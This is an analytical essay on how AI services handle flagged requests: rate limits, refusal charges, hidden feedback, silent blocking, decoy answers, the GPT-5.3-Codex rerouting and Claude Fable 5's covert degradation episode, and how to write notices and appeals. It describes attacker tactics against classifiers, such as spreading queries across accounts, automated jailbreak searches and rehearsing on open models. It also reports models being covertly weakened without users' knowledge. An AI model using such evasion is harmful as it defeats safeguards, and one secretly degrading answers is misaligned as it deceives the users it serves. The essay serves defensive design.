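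Anthropic counts refused requests towards a customer's rate limit. At 1,000 requests a day, a search that needs 700,000 requests would take one account almost two years, but it would take 100 accounts only a week. Attackers on Facebook created parallel fake accounts for this purpose, so a limit on each account is useful only if the service can link related accounts or make new ones hard to open.

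A service can set a separate limit on flagged requests that is much stricter than its limit on all requests. If it allows 20 flagged requests a day and flags half of an attacker's requests, he can make only about 40 requests a day from each account. Most users would never reach this limit, though security researchers might.

**Charging for refusals.** Anthropic says it charges for some requests it refuses, in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The table gives its policy as of September 2026.

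| Category | Charge for a refusal before any output |
| --- | --- |
| Biology | Yes |
| Frontier model development | Yes |
| Extraction of reasoning | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other harms | No |
| No named category | No |

Anthropic may change the list as it continues to measure false positives. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the request and the text already written, whatever the category.

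If a service charges half a cent for each refused request, a user with ten mistaken refusals pays five cents, while an attacker with 100,000 refusals pays $500. But honest users' share of the total depends on the classifier's precision. If 90% of refusals in a category are correct, honest users pay for 100 of every 1,000, and if only 10% are correct, they pay for 900. This is a good reason to exempt cybersecurity from the charge, since legitimate work there often resembles an attack.

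A $500 charge won't stop a well-funded attacker, and someone using a stolen payment card won't pay it himself. If an attacker works through another company's app, that company gets the bill. Charging can discourage casual large-scale searches, but it can't replace closing the accounts responsible.

### Whether less feedback means more security

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who learns less succeeds less often. They used two systems that judge whether a request is safe, GPT-6 Astra and Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text. For each system, they took 50 blocked requests close to the threshold and ran an automated search for versions that would pass, with at most eight queries per request. In one condition the search received the judge's probabilities, and in the other it received only the action taken.

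| Judge | Successes with probabilities | Successes with the action only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 5 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

Hiding the probabilities did not clearly change the success rate, and the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. It did slow the search. On Jev, successful searches needed a median of six queries without the probabilities and four with them. If each failed query risks a flag, two more queries could matter to the attacker.

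The experiment doesn't show that feedback is harmless, because with so few requests it could have missed a moderate effect. The action was also more informative than a plain yes or no, since a request could be passed, blocked or sent for review. A message counted as a success if the judge let it through, whether or not a model would then have given a harmful answer.

Hiding the verdict may also not help much because the attacker can often judge the answer himself. If he asked for exploit code and the code works, he knows he got past the classifier. This is less true in biology, where he might need a laboratory to find out whether a set of instructions is correct.

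An attacker can also rehearse on an open model on his own computer, where no provider can count his failures. Debenedetti and colleagues note that attacks developed entirely on a substitute produce no flagged queries but have limited success, because the substitute differs from the real target. To build a closer copy, the attacker would have to collect verdicts from the real service, including on requests that it flags. Secrecy therefore remains useful, though less so than if attackers could not rehearse.

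Hiding a response altogether also has a drawback for the defender, because users can't report a mistake if they don't know that a classifier intervened. Anthropic, for example, asks users to report requests it has blocked by mistake and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers.

Testers need feedback too. Cunningham and colleagues relied on outside testers, with support from HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers. British and American government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the system. UK AISI gave its 2026 results to Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing them, and both companies developed countermeasures.

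A service doesn't have to give everyone the same feedback. It could show scores to testers with verified identities, who need them to measure how close an attack came to succeeding. An ordinary user can do little with a score of 0.83, but may be able to fix a request after learning that the classifier labeled it as a question about biological weapons.

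## Silent blocking and covert degradation

A service can also hide that a detector intervened. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with safeguards that many users couldn't see at work, and both companies made them visible soon afterwards.

### What the user can find out

Suppose a classifier flags a penetration tester's request for exploit code. The table shows five responses that keep information from the tester.

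| Response | What the tester receives | What the tester can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal without a reason | A message that the service won't answer | That the service refused, but not why |
| Silent blocking | Nothing, or an apparent technical fault | That something failed |
| Hidden rerouting | A weaker model's best attempt | Which model answered, if a log records it |
| Covert degradation | A deliberately worse answer | Very little without repeated tests |
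| Decoy answer | Fake code that looks real | That the code fails, after trying it |

A refusal without a reason is frustrating, but the tester knows the request was refused and can appeal or use another tool. Silent blocking looks like an outage, so the tester is likely to try again. If the service counts each attempt as another flag, the tester unknowingly harms their account's standing.

Hidden rerouting is a fallback to a weaker model without telling the tester. The weaker model still answers as well as it can, and its name may appear in a technical record. Covert degradation leaves no such trace, because the log correctly names the model the tester chose. The tester would have to notice that the answers had got worse, which is difficult because a model's answers vary anyway. If a model normally completed 80% of a certain kind of task and a weakened version completed 60%, a tester who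 already knew the normal rate would need about 30 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Few people keep the records needed to do this.

A decoy answer goes further because it is meant to make the user believe something false. Covert degradation differs little from a decoy, since a user who receives a weakened answer will also wrongly assume the model was trying to help.

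Providers can disclose a policy without disclosing when they apply it. A company might say publicly that it weakens answers on a certain subject but never tell a user that it has weakened an answer they received.

### The email precedent

Mail server operators have faced a similar choice for decades. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008) defines SMTP, the standard by which servers pass email to one another. A server that accepts a message takes responsibility for delivering it, and must notify the sender if it can't. Spam made this rule hard to follow, because operators received far more unwanted bulk mail than mail people wanted.

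Klensin accepts that operators sometimes drop messages without telling anyone, but calls the practice "extremely dangerous". He reserves it for cases of "very high confidence that the messages are seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate", because misuse could undermine confidence in the whole mail system. If messages sometimes vanish, senders who get no reply can't be sure their messages arrived.

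The standard gives no figure for "very high confidence", but the earlier example with two classifiers shows how demanding it is. A request flagged by both had a 62% probability of being an attack, which was enough to justify a block. If the service blocked such requests silently, 38 of every 100 would be legitimate, and their senders would get no explanation. An AI service that followed the email rule would tell users about these blocks.

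Klensin also recommends that a server send no notice when it rejects a message for hostile content, unless the operator is confident that the notice will be useful. Senders can easily forge a return address, so a notice about a malicious email may go to a stranger. This reason for silence rarely applies to an AI service's user, who is connected and waiting for an answer, but it does apply to the author of an indirect prompt injection, who isn't part of the conversation.

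### Decoy answers

Decoys have a longer history in computer security. When an administrator repairs a flaw, attackers can tell because their attacks on it start to fail. *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020) describes an alternative called a honey-patch, which sends anyone who tries to exploit the flaw to an unrepaired copy of the system, where the attack appears to succeed while the defender studies it. This is a fairly safe use of deception because hardly anyone exploits a server flaw by accident.

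Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, applied the idea to automated jailbreaks. An automated attack typically sends a request, has a language model judge the answer, and uses a refusal to improve the next attempt. Their system, ProAct, tries to end the search early by convincing the judge that the attack has worked:

1. It watches the model's answers for refusals.
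2. If the model refuses, a second model writes a harmless fake answer. It works from a summary of the request, which makes it less likely to write something dangerous.
3. A third model judges whether the fake looks like a successful jailbreak and, if not, sends it back with criticism.

Some of the fakes were meaningless text in Morse code or Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), which made them look like hidden instructions. Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with four automated attacks and four collections of harmful requests. The table gives the attacks' success rates for two of the models on HarmBench, one of the collections.

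| Attack | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B with decoys | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini with decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 46% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| TAP | 67% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| DAGR | 85% | 38% | 32% | 3% |
| X-Teaming | 99% | 64% | 54% | 29% |

The drop in average success rate across all attacks and collections ranged from 11 percentage points on GPT-5-mini, which already resisted most attacks, to 61 points on a small Qwen model. Decoys worked least well against X-Teaming, which attacks over a whole conversation. They also helped when combined with an output filter. On GPT-4.1-mini, the filter alone reduced X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench from 77% to 14%, and adding decoys reduced it to 1%.

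ProAct intervenes only when the model would have refused anyway, so the experiment compares a decoy with a plain refusal. It is good evidence that refusals help automated attackers, but weaker evidence that decoys would work in practice. GPT-4.1-mini was both the attacker and the attacker's judge, and it also ran related parts of the experiment. A fake that fools one copy of a model may easily fool another, while a person who decoded the Morse code would see that it was nonsense. An attacker who knew about the decoys could also add a different judge or run any code the decoy contained.

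Zhao and colleagues argue that ProAct doesn't harm ordinary users because it acts only on requests that the model classifies as malicious. But models often refuse legitimate requests. If ProAct had replaced the refusals in the competition that Campbell studied, it would have given the defenders about 290 fake answers during an attack.

In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a defence that deceives attackers more gradually. One component slows the conversation with vague replies, another writes decoys that seem to bring the attacker closer to success, a third records the attacker's methods, and a fourth coordinates the others. They tested it on 100 attack conversations of three to ten turns and compared it with four other defences, most of which change the model's prompt.

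| Model | Successful attacks, best other defence | Successful attacks, HoneyTrap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

All four models tested are now old, and the differences on the two GPT models could easily be due to chance. The result for Gemini is clearer, but it doesn't show that deception was responsible, because HoneyTrap also adds several models that detect attacks. A fairer test would compare HoneyTrap with a system that uses the same detectors but gives an ordinary refusal. Language models also judged whether each decoy was misleading, so the experiment doesn't show how long a human attacker would believe one.

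Decoys can also help find out what a user wants. The system in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) offers "suspicious yet harmless" bait and observes whether the user follows it, asks for more detail or starts phrasing things evasively. Someone who is merely curious about a dangerous subject might ignore the bait. A penetration tester would probably take it because the work requires more detail about a flaw, so this evidence would be weakest in the cases where a service most needs it.

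A false positive does more harm when the response is a decoy rather than a block. An administrator who receives fake instructions for securing a server may follow them and leave the server open. Suppose a decoy does 50 units of harm to a legitimate user and a block does 10, while an attacker can still do 2 units of harm after a decoy and 5 after a block. The decoy would then be better only if the probability of an attack exceeded 93%.

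### Hidden rerouting in GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having high cybersecurity capability, so OpenAI added monitors that rerouted suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explained this policy and warned that the monitors could wrongly flag legitimate work as an attack. But at first, only an early test version of the Codex command-line program told users when their requests were rerouted. OpenAI said the other versions would do so within days.

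In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying subscriber wrote that the service worked normally on 12 February until it became much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named as the model that had answered. The rerouting later returned, even though the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI. A bug apparently caused OpenAI to flag some users by mistake, but nobody has established whether this subscriber was one of them.

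The subscriber was right to check the log, because speed is an unreliable sign of rerouting. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor on launch day and wondered whether heavy demand was the reason. It may well have been, but without a notice the user couldn't rule out rerouting.

OpenAI was applying these checks to whole accounts, so a programmer flagged by mistake could get weaker answers even on work that had nothing to do with security. Affected users could regain access to the model by joining OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

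OpenAI planned to show API customers an error if it revoked their access, while it was still adding notices for Codex users. By late April, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex users saw a notice when the service rerouted them and could report a mistake.

OpenAI had disclosed the policy from the start and was already adding notices by the time users complained, so the secrecy was probably due to unfinished software rather than strategy. Even so, users whose programming agent suddenly got worse were not told why.

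### Covert degradation in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its 319-page safety document described a safeguard for requests about frontier model development. Fable 5 would answer these requests without switching to another model, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were, and by design this would "not be visible to the user". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage.

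Anthropic listed three possible methods. It could change the prompt before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

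Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude could help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. In the same passage, quoted more fully in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it also promised that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests". That promise is hard to reconcile with a safeguard meant to make some answers less useful.

Weakening a model in only one subject also turned out to be difficult. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic tracked this as a possible welfare problem and says the version it launched didn't increase apparent distress.

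Anthropic said from the start that Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology safeguards would be visible, though some secondary reports describe them as hidden too. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch promise to inform users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to Opus 4.8. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, also contrasts these visible switches with the hidden safeguard.

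AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, wrote on Interconnects that a model is misaligned if it "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me." He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible switch for AI development, as it had for its other restricted subjects. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also worried that the secrecy would keep academics from measuring the model's abilities.

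Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The company apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Developers using its API would receive a reason for each refusal.

The change didn't satisfy everyone, because critics had objected both to the secrecy and to Anthropic restricting AI research at all while still using its own best model for it. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), welcomed the new visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi considered the restriction legitimate, even if Anthropic's motive was partly commercial, but called the hidden version a serious mistake.

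### The argument for silence

In its statement, which Willison reproduces, Anthropic explained why it had chosen an invisible safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Together with the usual reasons for secrecy, this gives the following argument:

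1. Attackers use feedback from a detector to get past it.
2. Silence withholds that feedback.
3. An invisible safeguard can therefore be narrower, and the provider can release it sooner.
4. Few honest users will get a worse answer because of it.
5. The security gained is worth more than the harm to those users.

The ProAct results support the claim that attackers use feedback, at least for automated attacks, which often failed once a decoy replaced the refusal. But ProAct gave attackers false information, while silence only withholds true information, which may achieve much less. When Li, Huang and colleagues hid a judge's probabilities from an automated search, the search's success rate didn't clearly change.

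Silent blocking conceals little, because a missing answer tells an attacker that the request failed. Hidden rerouting is little better if the attacker can read the model's name in a log, as the Codex subscriber did. Covert degradation conceals the most, but its targets in the Fable 5 case were unusually well placed to detect it, because companies that build frontier models test models routinely. They could run a few hundred tasks on Fable 5, compare the results with those of another model or an account with different access, and find the subjects on which it did unexpectedly badly.

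Anthropic's published description listed the subjects the safeguard targeted, so rivals knew which subjects to test. Only the particular requests that would trigger it remained secret, which could still slow a rival down. A small academic group would have found the same tests much harder to afford, and might have gone on using the weakened answers.

**A hidden safeguard might be narrower and arrive sooner.** If attackers can't see where a classifier's boundary lies, the provider has less need for the safety margin described earlier. Anthropic's later experience fits this reasoning. After deciding to make the safeguard visible, it told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It hasn't published figures for the two versions, so outsiders can't tell how much narrower the hidden one was.

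The argument that a covert safeguard saved time is less convincing. Anthropic announced a visible replacement a day after the launch and began introducing it that week. It may have moved that quickly only by accepting a cruder classifier, but a cruder visible safeguard was evidently available with little delay. Anthropic had already accepted many false positives in biology and cybersecurity in order to release earlier.

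A narrower safeguard is also better for honest users only if each mistake does roughly the same harm. In an earlier example, the loss from a visible fallback was 3 units. Suppose a covertly degraded answer does 20 units of harm to a legitimate user, who may spend days building on it. The hidden safeguard would do less total harm than the visible one only if it made fewer than 15% as many mistakes.

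Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%, or about one request in 3,300, includes correctly flagged requests as well as mistakes, so the number of honest users affected was presumably smaller. But the burden would have been very uneven. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to 30% of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because organisations that build AI systems tend to be heavy users, but it could still have been high enough to make the model useless for their main work.

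The estimate also leaves out people whose answers Anthropic did not alter. Every model sometimes gives a poor answer. Once users know that the provider may secretly weaken answers, they have to consider whether a particular poor answer was weakened deliberately. Suppose that 10% of ordinary answers and all weakened answers are poor.

| Share of a user's requests that the service weakens | Probability that a poor answer is a weakened one |
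| --- | --- |
| 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 17% |
| 30% | 81% |

An average user's suspicion would nearly always be wrong, so the objection that nobody could trust the model any more is too strong. The objection is much more persuasive for people who work near the restricted subject. A researcher who studies how to train small models can't tell which row of the table applies to them, because Anthropic didn't publish exactly what the classifier would flag. Even if the classifier never flagged them, they would have to check poor answers against another model or avoid Fable 5 for that work.

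Reliable notices prevent this problem. If a service always tells users when it intervenes, a poor answer without a notice is the model's own mistake, and the user can rewrite the prompt or report a fault. This helps even users who never receive a notice. But it works only if the provider has no hidden safeguards in any subject, since users have little reason to believe that a company willing to conceal one kind of intervention would announce all the others.

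Covert degradation can also distort tests of a model's ability. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, the same model without the extra safeguards, scored 88%. Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had ended in a safety refusal and a fallback to Opus 4.8, which helps explain the gap. An outside researcher testing a covertly weakened model would see only a lower score and might publish it as a measure of what the model can do.

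Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. The day after Fable 5's release, the Understanding AI writer asked it "What is protein?" and got a notice that the service had switched models. The mistake was obvious, and a day later the question got a normal answer. If Anthropic had covertly degraded biology answers instead, the writer might have received a poor explanation of protein, concluded that Fable 5 was bad at biology and never reported a false positive.

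Covert degradation should be compared with a visible refusal that gives no reason, rather than with a full explanation of every flag. An attacker learns from such a refusal only whether the request passed, which he can often discover anyway, while an honest user knows not to rely on the answer and to look for help elsewhere. Even where no law requires the service to notify users, covert degradation is therefore justified only if the benefit of concealing this small amount of information outweighs the additional harm it causes.

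Silent blocking is easier to defend when nobody will rely on the missing result and the evidence is close to conclusive. If an account sends 10,000 variations of a known jailbreak overnight, the service could reasonably stop processing them without explaining each block. A question about training infrastructure that a classifier has flagged once falls far short of that standard.

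## Messages, reasons and appeals

A notice about an intervention can tell the user that the service stopped or changed something, why it did so, what the user can do next, and whether the service is accusing them of breaking its rules. A notice can include any of these without the others. For example, "We can't show this answer" gives no reason, next step or accusation, while "You have violated our hacking policy" accuses the user without identifying the request.

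| Part of the notice | What a legitimate user gains | What an attacker gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That the service intervened | Knows not to wait for the answer or rely on it | Little, since he can usually see that the answer is missing |
| Why | Can fix the request or dispute the decision | Little from a broad subject, more from the exact words |
| What to do next | Can get the work done | Little from an appeal link, more from advice on wording |
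| Whether the user is accused | Knows whether the account is at risk | Knows when to slow down or change accounts |

Advice on what to do next is fairly safe if following it makes the request less dangerous. OpenAI's advice to leave out unnecessary exploit details meets this standard, because an attacker who follows it asks for less. Advice to write "proof of concept" instead of "exploit" would not, because it changes only the wording of the request.

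Knowing an account's standing can be more useful to an attacker than knowing why it was flagged. If a service suspends accounts after three strikes and shows users their count, an attacker with two strikes could move his dangerous requests to a new account and keep the old one for harmless work. A warning that further flags may lead to suspension, without the count, still prompts an honest user to contact support before the account is suspended.

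Fear of helping attackers can lead companies to withhold much more than this. Several moderation practitioners who took part in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said platforms believe that openness helps "bad actors" manipulate their systems. The study also notes that secrecy hurts the platforms, because outside experts can give less useful feedback on decisions they can't see.

### Messages in use

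The table compares five notices from real products.

| Notice | What happened | Reason | Next step | Accusation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic API refusal | Refusal | Policy area and short explanation, if the refusal has a named category | Sometimes a model to try | None |
| API7 gateway error | Block | Name of the filter | None | None |
| OpenAI, older wording: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" | Not stated | Subject | None | Implied |
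| OpenAI: "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time" | Delay | None | Retry with a faster model | None |
| OpenAI: "This content can't be shown" | Answer withheld | None | None | None |

When it refuses a request, Anthropic sends developers a category that their software can act on and an explanation for people to read. The example in its documentation is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." This describes the request without commenting on the user's motives. Developers learn from the documentation that benign security work can trigger the same category, but the example explanation omits this. If a developer displays it unchanged, a penetration tester may think the service has judged the work harmful. When a refusal has no named category, both fields are empty, so developers also need a general message of their own.

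The gateway in *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails* returns the error "request blocked by content policy", followed by the filter's name, which the operator chooses. In the example the name is "openai-moderation-input", which reveals whose filter it was and that it checked the request rather than the answer. A name like "weapons" would reveal the category, so an operator who wants to keep that hidden would need to choose a different one. This design works reasonably well inside a company, where an employee can ask the operator to check the log, but a member of the public using a chatbot built on the gateway may have nobody to ask.

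OpenAI's three notices appeared together in the June 2026 edition of its help page, which already explained that a notice doesn't by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation. But a user who saw only the older wording, which mentioned "multiple flags", could easily have concluded that OpenAI had found one.

In July OpenAI shortened the page, keeping the reassurance but removing the older wording and a useful explanation. According to the June edition, a high volume of potentially risky requests could lead OpenAI to run extra checks on every request from an account for a time, whatever the subject. A user who knew this could understand why even a question about recipes was slow. It is unclear from the shorter page whether OpenAI ended the practice or only stopped describing it.

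### Describing a flag without accusing the user

In the example at the beginning, a classifier flagged 1,000 requests, and 80 of them were attacks. If the service sent the message "You tried to misuse this service" each time, it would be wrong in 920 cases, whereas "Our system flagged this request" would be true in all of them. A service needs about as much evidence to accuse a user as to penalize them, because by accusing them it tells them that it has reached a conclusion about them.

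False accusations can also hurt people. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examines chatbot refusals experienced by people seeking mental health support. Many reported that the model had mistaken their intent for something risky, which left them frustrated, insulted and feeling watched. When one user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer, the chatbot replied, "I can't break curses for you." Mental health professionals in the study pointed out that a clinician would ask about the need behind a request. Programmers can resent a false accusation too, though probably less strongly than people seeking emotional support.

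A chatbot can apologise for refusing a request and still accuse the user of bad intent. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they often begin with an apology and then make the request seem more morally serious. "I'm sorry, but I can't help you harm others" is polite, but it implies that the user wants to harm others.

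### How people react to refusals

Experiments consistently show that people dislike bare refusals. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four ways of denying a request in two studies, one on technical limits and one on policy restrictions. Participants found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating and least useful, and generally liked denials that diverted them to something else.

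How much a reason helps seems to depend on how often people need one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, with answers that language models had written in advance. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. For half of those who saw refusals, each refusal included a short reason, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted. The table gives the average satisfaction with a refusal on a scale from 1 to 5.

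| Refusals among 18 answers | No reason | Short reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement of 0.68 points for rare refusals is clear, while the improvement for frequent ones could be due to chance. Even the larger gain is small compared with the difference between refusals and answers, which averaged about 1.9 points. Better wording probably can't make up for blocking a security researcher several times a day.

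These refusals expressed uncertainty, so they did not imply that the user was dangerous. They also gave no next step, so the experiment tests only the effect of giving a reason. A notice that also told people how to get an answer might have done better.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied safety refusals in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They asked 480 people to imagine having a harmless or a malicious motive for a request and to rate the response, which gave 3,840 ratings. The responses ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer. Participants rated refusals that gave a reason higher than flat ones, especially on transparency, and slightly higher than refusals that redirected the user. The most popular kind of refusal was "partial compliance", which gave general information without usable details. It lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

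Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete response with no explicit refusal. Participants rated these responses immediately and never had to use them. In practice, users wouldn't know that something was missing, which is also the drawback of covert degradation. A service could keep most of the benefit by giving the general information and adding a sentence about what it left out. The experiment didn't test that version, so nobody knows how popular it would be.

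Another reason not to choose notices by user satisfaction alone is that a company could end up favoring misleading ones. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

### Whether reasons change behaviour

Social networks have removed posts for many years, so they provide better evidence of how people respond to notices. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 907 Reddit users, taken a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to expect to post again. Some who received no notice made up their own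 theories of how moderation worked, which reinforced their resentment.

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations for removals had lower odds of having future posts removed. They also found no significant advantage for explanations from human moderators over those from automated accounts, so a service can explain its decisions at scale without a person writing each message.

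A study of Facebook comments comes closer to a graduated response. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million comments that classifiers had scored for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid a comment from the default view. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the commenter, sometimes with a further penalty. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so a difference in what the commenters did next was probably due to Facebook's action.

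Users broke the rules less often after a comment was deleted. They also posted less at first, but only the improvement in behaviour lasted. Hiding comments had small effects that could be due to chance. The warning may explain the difference between deletion and hiding, but deletion also removed the comment completely, and removal can have an effect of its own. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) found that removing comments in a Reddit debating community reduced rule-breaking, at least in the short term. The Facebook results show that a penalty the user knows about can change behaviour, but they don't show how much of the change came from the warning.

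The length of a notice may also matter. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit. Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more repeat violations, and the association was almost five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. Messages that explained causes were associated with fewer repeat violations. Moderators may write longer messages to people who have behaved worse, so the length may not have caused the violations. Still, the results don't support long messages, and a short explanation of the cause seems a better choice.

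On Reddit, fewer removals can mean that users learned the rules or that they learned how to avoid the moderators. Similarly, if an AI service flags fewer requests after it starts giving reasons, it should check a sample of unflagged requests before concluding that users have become more careful.

### True reasons that don't help

A notice can give a correct reason and still leave the user no better off. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a rejection. A language model tells the family only about the assets. If they reduce their assets and reapply, they will still be rejected because of the home.

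An explanation of a refusal has what Arunkumar V calls recourse validity if changing the facts it cites, while still asking for the same thing, can change the decision. When several independent reasons each justify the refusal, the explanation has to cover all of them. In tests of 20 language models on seven sets of rules, 17,859 explanations gave at least one complete and correct reason for a denial that could have several reasons. In 37% of these cases, an applicant who acted on the explanation would still have been denied. The most capable models did much better, giving explanations that could help reverse the denial in 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons.

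According to OpenAI's June page, either the current request or the account's recent history could trigger extra checks. If the notice mentioned only the request, a user might spend an hour rewording it even though the history alone was enough to trigger the check. In Anthropic's apps, an earlier flagged message can trigger another fallback even if the new question is harmless.

The study used written rules, which a program can search to find every reason behind a decision. A classifier has no such rules to search, so its operator can't always work out what would have changed the score. Arunkumar V also points out that naming every reason can help an adversary probe a policy. A service can avoid much of this difficulty by telling the user whether the problem lies in the request, the earlier conversation or the account's history. An honest user would then know whether to edit the message, start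 a new conversation or contact support, and an attacker wouldn't learn which words to avoid.

### Rewriting a notice

OpenAI's older wording, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", is a good candidate for rewriting. Suppose the service is running extra checks on every request from an account because of its recent history, as the June page described. A better notice might read:

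> We are running an extra safety check on this request, so the answer may take longer. Our automated system flagged several recent cybersecurity requests from your account as potentially risky. For now, the check applies to all your requests, on any subject. We have not found that you broke our rules, and you don't need to do anything. You can wait for the answer or retry with a faster, less capable model. If you do authorised security work, you can apply for trusted access. To report a mistake, you can contact support and quote reference 4821.

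| Change | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| The notice begins with the current request | The old wording doesn't tell the user whether an answer is coming |
| It attributes the flags to an automated system | The user can tell that software made the judgement and may be wrong |
| It gives the account's history as the cause | Rewording the current request won't end the checks |
| It mentions other subjects | A slow answer about recipes would otherwise look like a fault |
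| It denies that there has been a finding of misuse | Many of the people who see the notice will be innocent |
| It offers a choice of models | Someone in a hurry can get an answer now |
| It mentions trusted access | A security professional will probably trigger the check again |
| It includes a reference number | Support staff can find the event without asking the user to send confidential work |

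The notice leaves out the flagged requests, their scores and the number of flags that started the checks. A penetration tester would like to see the flagged requests, and the service could show them to people it has verified. The notice also gives no end date. OpenAI explained in June that new activity could extend the period, so any date might prove wrong.

The notice is about 100 words long, which is too long to repeat with every answer. The service could show it once and then display "Extra safety check running" with a link to the full text. If the service later concludes that the user broke its rules, it should send a different notice, because the original notice's denial would no longer be true.

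### Appeals

Even a clear notice does little to help a wrongly suspended user unless a person can correct the mistake. OpenAI has different appeal routes for different enforcement actions.

| Action | How the user can challenge it |
| --- | --- |
| Withheld answer or extra check | Feedback button, or a message to support after repeated mistakes |
| Account warning | Link in the warning email, or an online form |
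| Temporary suspension | Link in the suspension email |
| Permanent closure | Link in the closure email, or a separate form |

For a blocked request, OpenAI asks users for the exact notice, the model and product, the time and time zone, the request ID if available, and a short description of the task. Most of these details are easy to provide because the user has just seen the notice. OpenAI tells users to leave out passwords and confidential data. The feedback button is less useful as an appeal, because OpenAI uses the feedback to improve its systems and warned on its June page that it wouldn't immediately lift checks on the account.

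OpenAI asks users who appeal an account warning or closure for their user and organisation codes, relevant information about the account's activity, and their reasons for thinking the decision was wrong. If someone else may have used the account, it also asks for the dates and the steps taken to secure it. This matters because an attacker with a stolen password can get an innocent person banned.

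An innocent user may find it hard to explain why a decision was wrong without knowing what led to it. The developer mentioned earlier appealed a cyber abuse warning and still didn't learn which prompt had triggered it. A user who has lost access may also be unable to reread old conversations. The notice could at least give the date and general subject of the activity. This may be enough for someone who sent five requests that day to identify the problem, while an attacker who sent 200 would learn much less.

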